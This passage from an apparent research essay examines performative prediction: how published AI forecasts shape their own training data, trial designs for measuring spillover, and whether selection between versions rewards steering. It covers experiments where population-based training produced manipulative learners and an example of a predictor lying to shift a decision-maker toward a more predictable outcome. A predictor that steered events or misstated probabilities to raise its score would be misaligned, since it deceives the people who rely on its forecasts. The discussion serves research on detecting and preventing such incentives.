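Retraining on these cases moves both forecasts from 6 to 7.8, then 8.8, then 9.5. They settle at about 10.4, close to the 10.5 that both would reach if neither predictor withheld anything. If a single random draw decided for both predictors, they would always withhold together, and retraining would give both the correct forecast of 6.

Withholding more answers independently helps, but slowly.

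| Answers each predictor withholds | Forecast both learn |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.39 |
| 10% | 9.52 |
| 50% | 7.29 |
| 90% | 6.19 |

Extrapolating from small changes would not fix the estimate. A straight line through the results for 1% and 10% gives an undisturbed profit of 0.85 at 100%, but the true value is 6.

Each developer could also run a flawless randomised trial and conclude that its own predictor hardly matters. With both forecasts at 10.39, the company earns 10.43 on average when predictor 1 publishes and 10.39 when it does not. Predictor 1's measured influence is therefore 0.04, and so is predictor 2's. Yet the company earns 4.43 more than it would if neither published. Each certificate is correct about the effect of withdrawing one predictor alone, but adding the two effects does not give the effect of withdrawing both.

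This kind of leak does not affect every outcome. Someone who will succeed unless told that he will fail does equally well after silence and after an encouraging forecast, so encouragement from a second predictor does not change his result. The error arises when the outcome moves with the forecast, including when the forecast is self-defeating. For example, two predictors of the noon queue, each withholding 1% of forecasts, would settle at 66.9, almost the same as the 66.7 reached without any withholding.

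Developers could coordinate by sharing a random number generator and applying it to the same questions in the same way. Or they could publish lists of what they withheld, so that each could train only on cases that everybody withheld. If two developers each withheld 1% of questions independently, both would withhold the same question only once in 10,000. A service that answers a billion questions a day would have 100,000 such cases daily, but a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would have two a year. With five developers, even a billion shared questions a day would produce only one such case every ten days. A shared random draw avoids this problem, but the developers must then agree on which questions count as the same, such as whether asking if a company's profit will rise is the same as asking whether to buy its shares.

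Hubinger and colleagues doubt that hiding one model's answers is enough. A model told to assume that nobody will read its output may still expect other predictive models to anticipate what it would have said and people to act on what those models report. Models trained in similar ways are likely to make similar predictions, so withholding one assistant's answer hides little if another assistant gives much the same one. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that people probably need to ask about a world with no powerful AI. Developers can't collect withheld cases from such a world, though they can describe it in a question.

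*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) treats the data as dependent on every deployed model, written D(θ₁, …, θₙ). A developer who withholds answers changes only one of those models. How much the others matter depends on whom they reach. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* distinguishes banks that compete for the same customers, banks with separate customers who also watch what other banks do, and banks whose customers are completely isolated. Only a bank with isolated customers could safely withhold answers without consulting the others.

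### Whole places and whole periods

If influence passes between neighbours but not between towns, a developer can withhold answers from whole towns chosen at random. This keeps spillover out of the comparison but reduces precision, because the effective sample size is closer to the number of towns than to the number of people. The same applies to hospitals. Suppose local differences give hospitals' readmission rates a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Comparing 20 hospitals that use a score with 20 that do not gives a margin of error of 1.96 × 3 × √(2/20), or about 1.9 points, even if every hospital has a million patients. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take nearly 7,000 hospitals in each group.

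With only one town, a developer can turn the predictor off and on for everybody at random times. Researchers tested diets on dairy cows with such "switchback" designs in the 1930s, and online marketplaces use them now. These designs deal with spillover between people but are vulnerable to carryover, the influence of earlier periods on later ones. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) studied systems in which past effects fade at a steady rate or faster. They found that the error of an ordinary switchback shrinks with the cube root of the trial's length rather than the usual square root, so halving the error takes a trial eight times as long instead of four. Discarding the observations just after each switch almost restores the usual rate.

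How much data to discard depends on how long the predictor's answers continue to have an effect. If 40% of an effect on opinions remains after a month, as in the persuasion experiment with GPT-4o, and the effect keeps fading at that rate, about 1% remains after five months. Hu and Wager's result also doesn't apply to systems in which early effects accumulate or persist.

Software can preserve an AI system's influence while the system is unavailable. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of 5,868 AI outages, compares outages with automated trading on two blockchain networks. During OpenAI outages, operators of trading bots on Base, one of the two networks, launched new programs at about 0.76 times the usual rate (margin of error 0.59 to 0.99). Bots already running kept trading as before. A pure predictor would not write the bots' code, but its answers can shape a bank's lending rule or a hospital's treatment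 guideline that stays in use after the answers stop.

Such trials can yield many observations but few independent assignments, according to *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026). A developer who tosses a coin each month for ten months has only ten independent assignments, even if people ask billions of questions. The paper provides tests for carryover and for anticipation, which would occur if people asked their questions today because they knew an assistant would be off tomorrow. Its main test keeps false alarms to the stated rate even in small trials, but the developer must know how long carryover lasts.

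### Jobseekers who lost out to other jobseekers

Researchers can also measure spillover directly by randomizing twice, first to set the share of people treated in each area and then to choose who is treated. They can then compare untreated people in areas where many others were treated with people in areas where nobody was. According to *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), Philipson suggested such two-stage designs in 2000.

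*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used one to study a French scheme in which private agencies gave intensive counselling to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets to offer the scheme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers, then chose the individuals by lottery.

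After eight months, jobseekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than jobseekers in the same areas who weren't offered it. But those who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than jobseekers in areas where nobody was. Most of the apparent benefit seems to have come at other jobseekers' expense, and the remaining gain of about 0.4 points was too small to distinguish from zero.

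The jobseekers without an offer were in the same position as withheld cases. Using them to estimate how graduates fare without the scheme would have underestimated graduates' chance of a stable job by about 2 percentage points, and a larger sample from the same areas would not have corrected the error.

The evidence for spillover in the full sample is fairly weak. The 2.1-point effect was significant only at the 10% level, and a similar effect of 1.3 points on fixed-term contracts was not significant. The effect appeared among men but not women, and the researchers had no solid explanation for this. They also could not show that it grew with the share of jobseekers offered counselling, but the trial had little power to detect such a pattern. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share from 25% to 75% changed the treatment of fewer than one young jobseeker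 in ten. The effect was clearer where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, estimates it at 7.7 points in extremely competitive job markets.

The experiment also had an equivalent of the second predictor. In July 2008 the ministry invited bids for another counselling scheme, which paid the agencies better. Jobseekers from the control groups began to enrol in it, particularly where the agencies already had offices. Crépon and colleagues left the last three monthly cohorts out of their analysis. They could do this because they knew when the new scheme began and could see the enrolments in the records, but a developer may never learn which of its withheld users consulted a rival assistant.

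A second draw is not always necessary. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* points out that researchers can measure spillover whenever every combination of treatments has some chance of occurring. If three patients share a nurse and a separate coin toss decides whether she sees each score, she will see none of the three about one time in eight. But if a thousand patients affect one another and the hospital withholds each score with a 1% chance, it will in practice never withhold all thousand at once.

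### When nobody knows who affects whom

Two-stage and regional designs require some idea of where influence stops. Sävje and colleagues ask what a trial can show without that knowledge, and reach a more encouraging answer than the textbooks they quote. They define the expected average treatment effect as the effect of changing one person's treatment while everyone else's stays the same, averaged over people and over the possible random assignments. The ordinary difference between two randomised groups approaches this effect as the trial grows, provided that people don't affect one another too much.

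Sävje and colleagues measure entanglement by counting how many people in the trial are linked to each person, where two people are linked if some single person's treatment affects them both. Call the average d. If a coin toss decides each of n treatments, the error is roughly proportional to √(d/n). A million patients with d = 100 would then give about the same precision as 10,000 patients who did not affect one another. If d grows in proportion to n, the guarantee fails, and they proved that no method of random assignment can restore it. A developer would then need another assumption, such as that the spillovers are very weak. One would expect entanglement on this scale from a national market, or from an answer that changes the news everybody reads.

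Even a perfect estimate would measure a narrower effect than the one the developer wants to know. In the example with two predictors, it would be 0.04, the change when one predictor withholds its forecast, rather than 4.43, the change when both do. Sävje and colleagues cite a proof that, under similar conditions, no method is guaranteed to approach the all-or-nothing effect as the trial grows, even if the researchers know who affects whom.

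A trial can also miss an effect completely. Suppose the lottery always selects exactly half the people for treatment, and each person's outcome equals the total number treated. Treating one more person would raise everyone's outcome by one. But everyone in the trial has the same outcome, so the difference between the groups is always zero.

Markets are easier in one respect, because developers can observe the prices through which much of the influence passes. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021) show in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* that an ordinary trial can recover the direct effect of a treatment in a market. To get the indirect effect, researchers also need to estimate how supply and demand respond to prices, and the paper proposes a new kind of experiment for this. The method would not capture influence that spreads through imitation or opinion.

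### When no place is unexposed

Crépon and colleagues could measure spillover because some areas had no scheme at all. Without such areas, a developer can only compare higher exposure with lower exposure and then extrapolate to no exposure. In the example of the companies, that extrapolation turned 6 into 0.85.

Governments occasionally create an area without normal access to a predictor, but people find ways to reach it anyway. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that after Italians lost normal access to ChatGPT in 2023, searches about virtual private networks jumped on the first working day and stayed above the expected level for several days. More Italians also began to use hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that individual productivity recovered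 relatively quickly after the ban took effect, which is consistent with users getting around it.

Volunteers are hard to keep unexposed too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced programmers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI. The programmers' tools do more than answer questions, but people who depend on a predictor's answers could likewise leave a comparison group that has to work without them.

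### One hospital, one housing market, a billion users

When one hospital uses a score, patients at hospitals that have never used it are unexposed, except perhaps for a few affected by doctors or patients who move between hospitals. An individual score stops mattering within weeks or months, but what doctors have learned from the scores may last for years. Doctors may also ask a general assistant about a patient whose score is missing, and the hospital's data are then clean only to the extent that it controls that assistant.

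A two-stage trial could settle whether one hospital's withheld cases are good enough. Twenty hospitals would go without the score, and 20 would use it but withhold it for 10% of patients. Researchers would compare the withheld patients with those at the hospitals without a score. If each hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, about half of them return, and local changes since before deployment vary by 1 point, the margin of error after a year would be about 0.8 points. A larger gap would reveal spillover like that in the nurse example and show how much to correct for it. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) gives methods for choosing the size of such trials and suggests extending them over time, which would show whether doctors' learning makes the gap grow.

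When a house-price website covers the whole country, the developer can create an unexposed town only by hiding every estimate there, and rival websites would have to hide theirs too. Past estimates would still influence prices through recorded sales. If each six-month round of sales retains half the error of the previous round, a uniform overvaluation of 5% takes two years to shrink to 0.3%. A trial in such a town would therefore have to run for more than two years before its data were worth using.

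If estimates were hidden in 100 towns and shown in another 100, and local price growth varied by 4 percentage points over the period, the margin of error would be about 1.1%, or $4,400 on a $400,000 house. The trial could detect a 5% overvaluation that feeds fully into prices, but not the few dollars that a single mistaken estimate adds to distant sales. A further group of towns with half the estimates hidden would show how much influence passes between neighbours. The developer could set the boundaries by grouping homes that buyers view together, as the Airbnb researchers did. The trial would still miss any influence that reaches all towns equally, for example through the lending rules of a national bank.

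ChatGPT, a general assistant, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by autumn 2026, up from 800 million a year earlier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). A comparison group of non-users would have shrunk by 400 million during a one-year trial, and those who remained would still have worked, traded and talked with users. An answer's influence may end within hours if it concerns today's bus times, or last as long as people read a published article that it changed.

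A developer with that many users can measure the effect of giving one more person an answer to within 0.1 points. No experiment now available can measure the combined effect of all assistants on a country's opinions or language to within any stated tolerance. There are too few comparable countries, none is reliably unexposed, and a shutdown would have to last for months without people evading it.

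Withholding forecasts by subject is more promising. The developers of the main assistants could agree on 1,000 small companies, draw 500 by lottery, and refuse all forecasts about those 500 for a year. Comparing the two groups' profits would show the effect of forecasts about particular companies. To measure how forecasts about one company affect its competitors, the developers could leave some industries out of the lottery and answer no questions about any company in them. The comparison would not detect influence on the economy as a whole, because that would reach every company. The same approach would work for noon queues at a thousand offices, but not for a national election, because there is only one and every voter takes part in it.

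## Whether influenced data reward a predictor for steering events

How much a developer needs certified data depends on which harm it wants to prevent. Influenced data alone can bias a predictor's estimates, as when simple retraining gave an estimate of 66.7 for a noon queue that would have been 100 if undisturbed. Steering, or giving answers because of the outcomes they bring about, also requires a training signal that favours answers for their effects. A training signal is whatever changes a model during training or chooses between versions of it. A developer who kept the effects of answers out of this signal could train on influenced data without rewarding steering, though the estimates might still be biased.

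Suppose a developer runs a predictor in many similar towns, and in each town it publishes the probability that a local bank will fail within the year. If the forecast is below 20%, the share of banks that fail is 2.5% plus half the forecast. A forecast of 20% or more alarms large depositors, and the share becomes 25% plus half the forecast. Only two forecasts, 5% and 50%, equal the share of banks that fail after they are published, so both are calibrated.

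In the earlier example of bank runs, refitting the forecast to the latest failure rate leads to 5% if the first forecast is below 20% and to 50% otherwise. How easy each result is to predict does not affect which one refitting reaches.

Suppose the developer releases a version that forecasts a 5% chance of bank failure in some towns and a version that forecasts 50% in others, then keeps the more accurate one. The expected squared error of a calibrated forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 for 5% and 0.25 for 50%. With only 20 independent banks for each version, the 5% version would lose about once in 3,000 comparisons. This choice saves banks only because survival is easier to predict here. If the self-consistent forecasts were 50% and 97%, the same rule would keep the 97% version, and nearly every bank would fail.

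The developer could instead run both versions on the same banks and publish only one of the forecasts.

| Published forecast | Expected error of the 5% version | Expected error of the 50% version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.4525 | 0.25 |

In this comparison, whichever version is published wins. This preserves an existing bias but does not favour the more predictable outcome, because both versions are tested on the same banks. So two ways of choosing between versions can reward different things even when their data are equally influenced.

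### The path from an answer to its grade

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to find such rewards before training starts. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are decisions and others are utilities, the quantities that the decision-maker tries to maximise. For a predictor, the answer is the decision and the grade is the utility. The developer first deletes arrows that carry information the decision-maker cannot use. An incentive to control some quantity is then possible if and only if a chain of the remaining arrows leads from that quantity to the utility.

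People usually read a predictor's answer and act on it, and the predictor's grade depends on what happens next. The predictor can therefore have an incentive to control events, and its answers give it a way to do so. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that forecasts a company's bankruptcy and so causes investors to abandon the company.

A path in the graph shows only that the incentive can exist for some parameter values. The absence of a path is more useful to a developer because it rules out the incentive for all parameter values. Erasure removes the arrow from the answer to the world in the cases that are graded. Grading answers against records that were complete before the predictor answered has the same effect, even if an older predictor influenced those records.

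The diagram describes a system that gives whichever answer maximises its grade. Training may not produce such a system, and some calculus shows why. Let R(q) be the share of banks that fail when the forecast is q. The expected squared error is

L(q) = q² − 2qR(q) + R(q)

and its slope is

L′(q) = 2(q − R(q)) + R′(q)(1 − 2q)

The term 2(q − R(q)) measures how far the forecast is from the outcome. The term R′(q)(1 − 2q) measures how much the forecast's influence on the outcome makes it easier or harder to predict.

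Most modern models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each internal setting in the direction that would have reduced the error on a recorded case. The recorded outcome is a fixed number, so the adjustment leaves out the term with R′. Training therefore stops where q = R(q), at 5% or 50%. A method that followed the full slope, including that term, would not stop at 5%, where the term is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. It would keep lowering the forecast to 0%. At that forecast, 2.5% of banks fail, so the forecast is false, but its expected error is only 0.025.

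### Learning from one case at a time

An answer can also make later questions easier. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Partial Agency* (2019) that gradient descent on separate cases does little to reinforce answers that have this effect. Suppose a slightly wrong answer on Monday would make Tuesday's question much easier. Monday's update pushes the model away from the wrong answer. Tuesday's update strengthens the parts of the model that answered Tuesday's question, not the parts that made it easier.

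The manipulation could survive if the same parts happened to do both jobs. Demski thought this fragile, because other parts could give Tuesday's easy answer without having been penalised on Monday. He offered the argument as a rough intuition and made an exception for inner optimisers, parts of a trained model that search for ways to achieve some goal, because one coherent optimiser could receive the credit for both days. The argument also does not rule out manipulation in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results and often credits earlier actions for later rewards on purpose.

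The argument continued that October under John Maxwell's post *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), which held that a predictor would by default treat itself like any other object in the world, with no special tendency towards self-fulfilling prophecies. Lukas Finnveden agreed for a model trained on fixed records and then frozen. But if developers let a model forecast the real future and trained it on what followed, he expected training to favour models that find self-consistent forecasts. Maxwell replied that gradient descent does not take into account how a forecast will change the data. Finnveden was more confident that his argument held for methods that try random changes until something works, and the two had partly been describing different kinds of training.

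AI safety researchers discussed an extreme case that year, in which a training method leaves a model alone after each correct answer and scrambles all its settings after each wrong one. Suppose an honest model is right 90% of the time, and a manipulative one is right 99% of the time because its answers make later questions easier. The honest model lasts 10 questions on average and the manipulative one 100. If scrambling is equally likely to produce either, the manipulative model will be in use ten times as long, even though the method checks only the current answer. A developer who wants to know whether training rewards steering therefore has to consider which models persist, as well as how each answer is graded.

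Even without such selection, events can drift towards what a predictor forecasts. In the discussion under Maxwell's post, Demski imagined someone who often does whatever is predicted of him. His behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the regularity, and his behaviour becomes more regular still. Another comment described a simple model in which A happens 99% of the time when it is predicted, and B happens every time it is predicted. Each prediction is drawn at random, in proportion to how often each outcome has occurred. If the predictor is refitted each round to the latest outcomes, the share of A falls by 1% a round, halves in 69 rounds and eventually vanishes.

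This is bias by the definitions used here, because the predictor forecasts B only when its data support B. People who would have preferred A still lose it. In practice, drift follows whatever reactions people already have, whereas a predictor rewarded for steering could learn new ways to provoke reactions.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* whether changing the training method can lead a learner to steer events even when the measure of performance stays the same. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. They worried that developers might rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing what keeps it hidden.

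In one test, a predictor forecast two numbers, both drawn at random around zero. The best forecast for each is zero. But if the predictor guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no random variation on the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance later. Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made such guesses.

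The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly alters every learner's training settings, such as the size of each update. With large populations, the predictors often learned to guess above 0.5. An unusually manipulative learner was more likely to appear in a larger population, and shorter intervals between replacements gave it more chances to be copied.

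A second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but a learner that always cooperates gets 0 a round and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the learners to value only the current round, so they should have defected. Ordinary learners did, but population-based training again produced cooperation, even when selection took place after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher score in any given round.

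This correlation can mislead a learner even without selection. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Because the learner usually repeats its last action, it mostly records 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, so cooperation can look as good as defection or better. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning chooses actions rather than fitting forecasts to records, so the result does not apply directly to a predictor. But it shows that designing a learner to ignore the future may not prevent this behavior.

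To reduce steering, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that a learner that made its environment easier left the benefit to the next one. This context swapping reduced steering to close to the level of ordinary training in both tests. With 10 learners and selection at every step, however, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

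The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where each recommended article increased a reader's interest in its topic and readers returned more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Compared with other recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained this way changed their audience more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Because the shift in readers was built into the simulation, the experiment can't show how large it would be in a real service. It does suggest that weak predictors may pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

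### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to keep this kind of signal out of the Scientist AI altogether. Under their rule, the training objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) may not favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. Developers must compare checkpoints on the fixed dataset. Under this rule, the developer could refit the bank forecast but could not keep whichever version did best in its own towns.

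The paper also gives a mathematical version, called consequence-invariance. Take a relabelling σ that exchanges possible futures but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such relabelling. The exact Bayesian posterior has this property, but a half-trained predictor usually lacks it, because its errors need not be symmetrical. The design therefore requires only that training treat relabelled predictors alike. If a training process rewarded predictors for making the coin land heads, swapping the labels would change which predictors it favoured, so it would fail the requirement.

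A random walk shows what the property rules out. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step right equals the published forecast but is limited to between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The marker would move right by half a step per turn on average and reach +10 after about 20 turns, and every forecast along the way would be calibrated.

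Swapping left and right exchanges equally likely futures, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two sides as mirror images. If it forecasts 75% at −5, it must forecast 25% at +5, so it cannot push the marker towards +10 from every position. Choosing predictors by their accuracy after deployment would favour strong pushes in either direction equally, because a forecast of 75% or 25% has an expected error of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

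Bengio and colleagues state two limits to the example. A predictor could still hold the marker near 0, because pushing it inwards from both sides is symmetrical. The protection also depends on how many of the world's symmetries can be expressed in the predictor's questions, which the paper does not analyse. This second limit could matter a great deal in practice, because a bank's failure and its survival, unlike the two directions in the random walk, are generally not mirror images.

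The paper also concedes that consequence-invariance is hard to test or certify from a predictor's answers. An auditor could more easily read the training code and the rules for choosing checkpoints. The certificate would then describe how the developer trained the predictor, and nobody would have to trace the predictor's influence on each observation.

### When each version shapes the next one's world

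Version 2 of a predictor learns from data that version 1 influenced. Retraining alone does not restore the reward for steering, because version 1 is not rewarded for its effects on version 2's data. Retraining can still pass a bias from version 1 to version 2, as in the towns where the forecast settles at 50%.

One exception can arise if the records show that earlier versions' forecasts tended to push events in a particular direction. If version 2 expects its own forecasts to do the same, that expectation can be self-fulfilling. A comment under Maxwell's post described a predictor that believes it always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. When someone asks it a question, that answer comes true, so its belief about itself is correct. This can happen even if training never rewards paperclips. But the predictor would first have to acquire that belief, and it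 would be a strange one to start with among the many possible.

Choosing between versions of a predictor by their results directly restores the reward for steering events. It works like population-based training with months between rounds, and it requires no intention to steer. Suppose that 100 firms each forecast bank failures in a separate town, half of them publishing 5% and half 50%. Every year the 20 firms with the worst records go out of business, and new firms that copy the most accurate ones replace them. The number publishing 50% falls from 50 to 30, then 10, then none. Competition selects between the firms by their results even if each firm trained its model only on fixed records and obeys a rule against choosing checkpoints by results. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists economic competition among the ways predictors could come to manipulate outcomes without any gradient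 that rewards it.

Such selection has a limited effect, because keeping the best of ten candidates makes any rare kind of model at most ten times as likely as it would be by chance. Doing this every month for five years could multiply that chance by at most 10⁶⁰. In Bengio and colleagues' example of serious harm, a safety monitor for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 10,000 separate conversational turns. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, far too small for monthly selection to make them likely.

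But the errors need not be independent, and the paper's theorem does not assume they are. One general tendency to underestimate risk could produce all 10,000 errors. If one candidate in a million had that tendency, six rounds of selection could in principle find it. Selection between versions is therefore a more plausible source of simple, uniform steering, such as always publishing the calmer forecast, than of an elaborate plan.

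Selection can do little to make a hospital's risk score steer events, because developers rarely update such scores and a score with a handful of inputs has few ways to influence anyone. A hospital may even want to select for effects. If it runs a trial and keeps whichever score leads to fewer deaths, it rewards the score for changing events, but openly and for a purpose patients share. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about a collision alarm, which works by making its own predictions false.

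The developer of an assistant with a billion users can compare many versions at once and see within days which one people prefer. It may choose versions by how often users return or how highly they rate the answers, even if it never measures forecast accuracy after deployment. Both measures depend on how the answers affect people, which is why Bengio and colleagues object to training on human ratings. Certifying that the training text was free of influence would not remove any of these signals.

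### Scoring predictors against each other

A developer that grades predictors on real outcomes can at least remove the reward for making those outcomes predictable. Hudson proposes grading two or more predictors on the same event and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. The expected squared error of a forecast q is (q − R)² + R(1 − R), where R is the true probability. The R(1 − R) term is the same for every predictor that forecasts the event, so subtracting the others' average cancels it. It did not cancel in the market example, because each firm had its own town.

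A predictor might still gain by pushing the outcome away from a rival's forecast. To deal with this, Hudson's design has predictors forecast what would happen under each action people might take in response. Once people have taken an action, the forecast for it can no longer influence their choice. But the predictors might lie to affect which action people take.

Hudson illustrates that danger with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. The developer grades a single predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor reports the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes action 1, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it instead reports only a 20% chance for action 1, the decision-maker takes action 2, whose result is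 easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

With two predictors, lying no longer gives a predictor an advantage. Suppose both understate the probability for action 1, and one of them switches to the honest 50%. The decision-maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each action, so she takes action 1. The honest predictor's expected score is −0.69 and the other's is −0.92. After subtracting the other predictor's score from each, the honest predictor gains 0.22 and the other loses 0.22. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own answers, the decision-maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and all the predictors are honest about that action.

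The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. When the predictors disagree, a decision-maker may also find it hard to stick to acting on the most favourable forecast. Averaging the forecasts works with two predictors, but with three or more, a single honest one may be unable to move the average enough to change the decision. In Hudson's toy experiments, models trained on the joint score did not learn to manipulate even where manipulation would otherwise have been rewarded. Joint scoring also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it did.

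Joint scoring does not correct bias. If both predictors forecast 50% for every bank and 50% fail, each gets a score of zero, and the scores give neither an incentive to change. Joint scoring also needs outcomes that someone can observe and grade, which an assistant's developer usually lacks.

### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test would train language models as forecasters in a simulated economy that reacts to their forecasts, and vary only how the developer chooses between versions. In the bank example, forecasts trained only by gradient descent on records should end near 5% or 50%, depending on where they began. If choosing versions by their accuracy after deployment rewards steering, forecasts should move towards the predictable outcome from every starting point and then go past it, such as to 3% when 4% of banks fail. An auditor could detect that error by checking calibration.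 Steering from 50% to 5% would leave no such error, so finding it would require many simulated towns with different starting forecasts.

Such a test would need strong models, because the simulated news service showed extra steering only above 60% accuracy. It should also include models that already search for good answers, because the argument from gradient descent is weakest for them. Bengio and colleagues suggest a related test, which is to search many predictors with similar training error for dangerous ones. Finding a large share would refute their claim that such predictors are rare, though finding none would not prove it.

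For predictors already in use, the most informative evidence would be a complete record of how the developer chose each version, showing which candidates it compared, on which data, and whether anyone had acted on the candidates' answers before the comparison. A hospital could fit this record on one page, but the record for a general assistant would have to cover every time the developer used people's reactions to compare versions. It would still leave out customers' choices between rival assistants.
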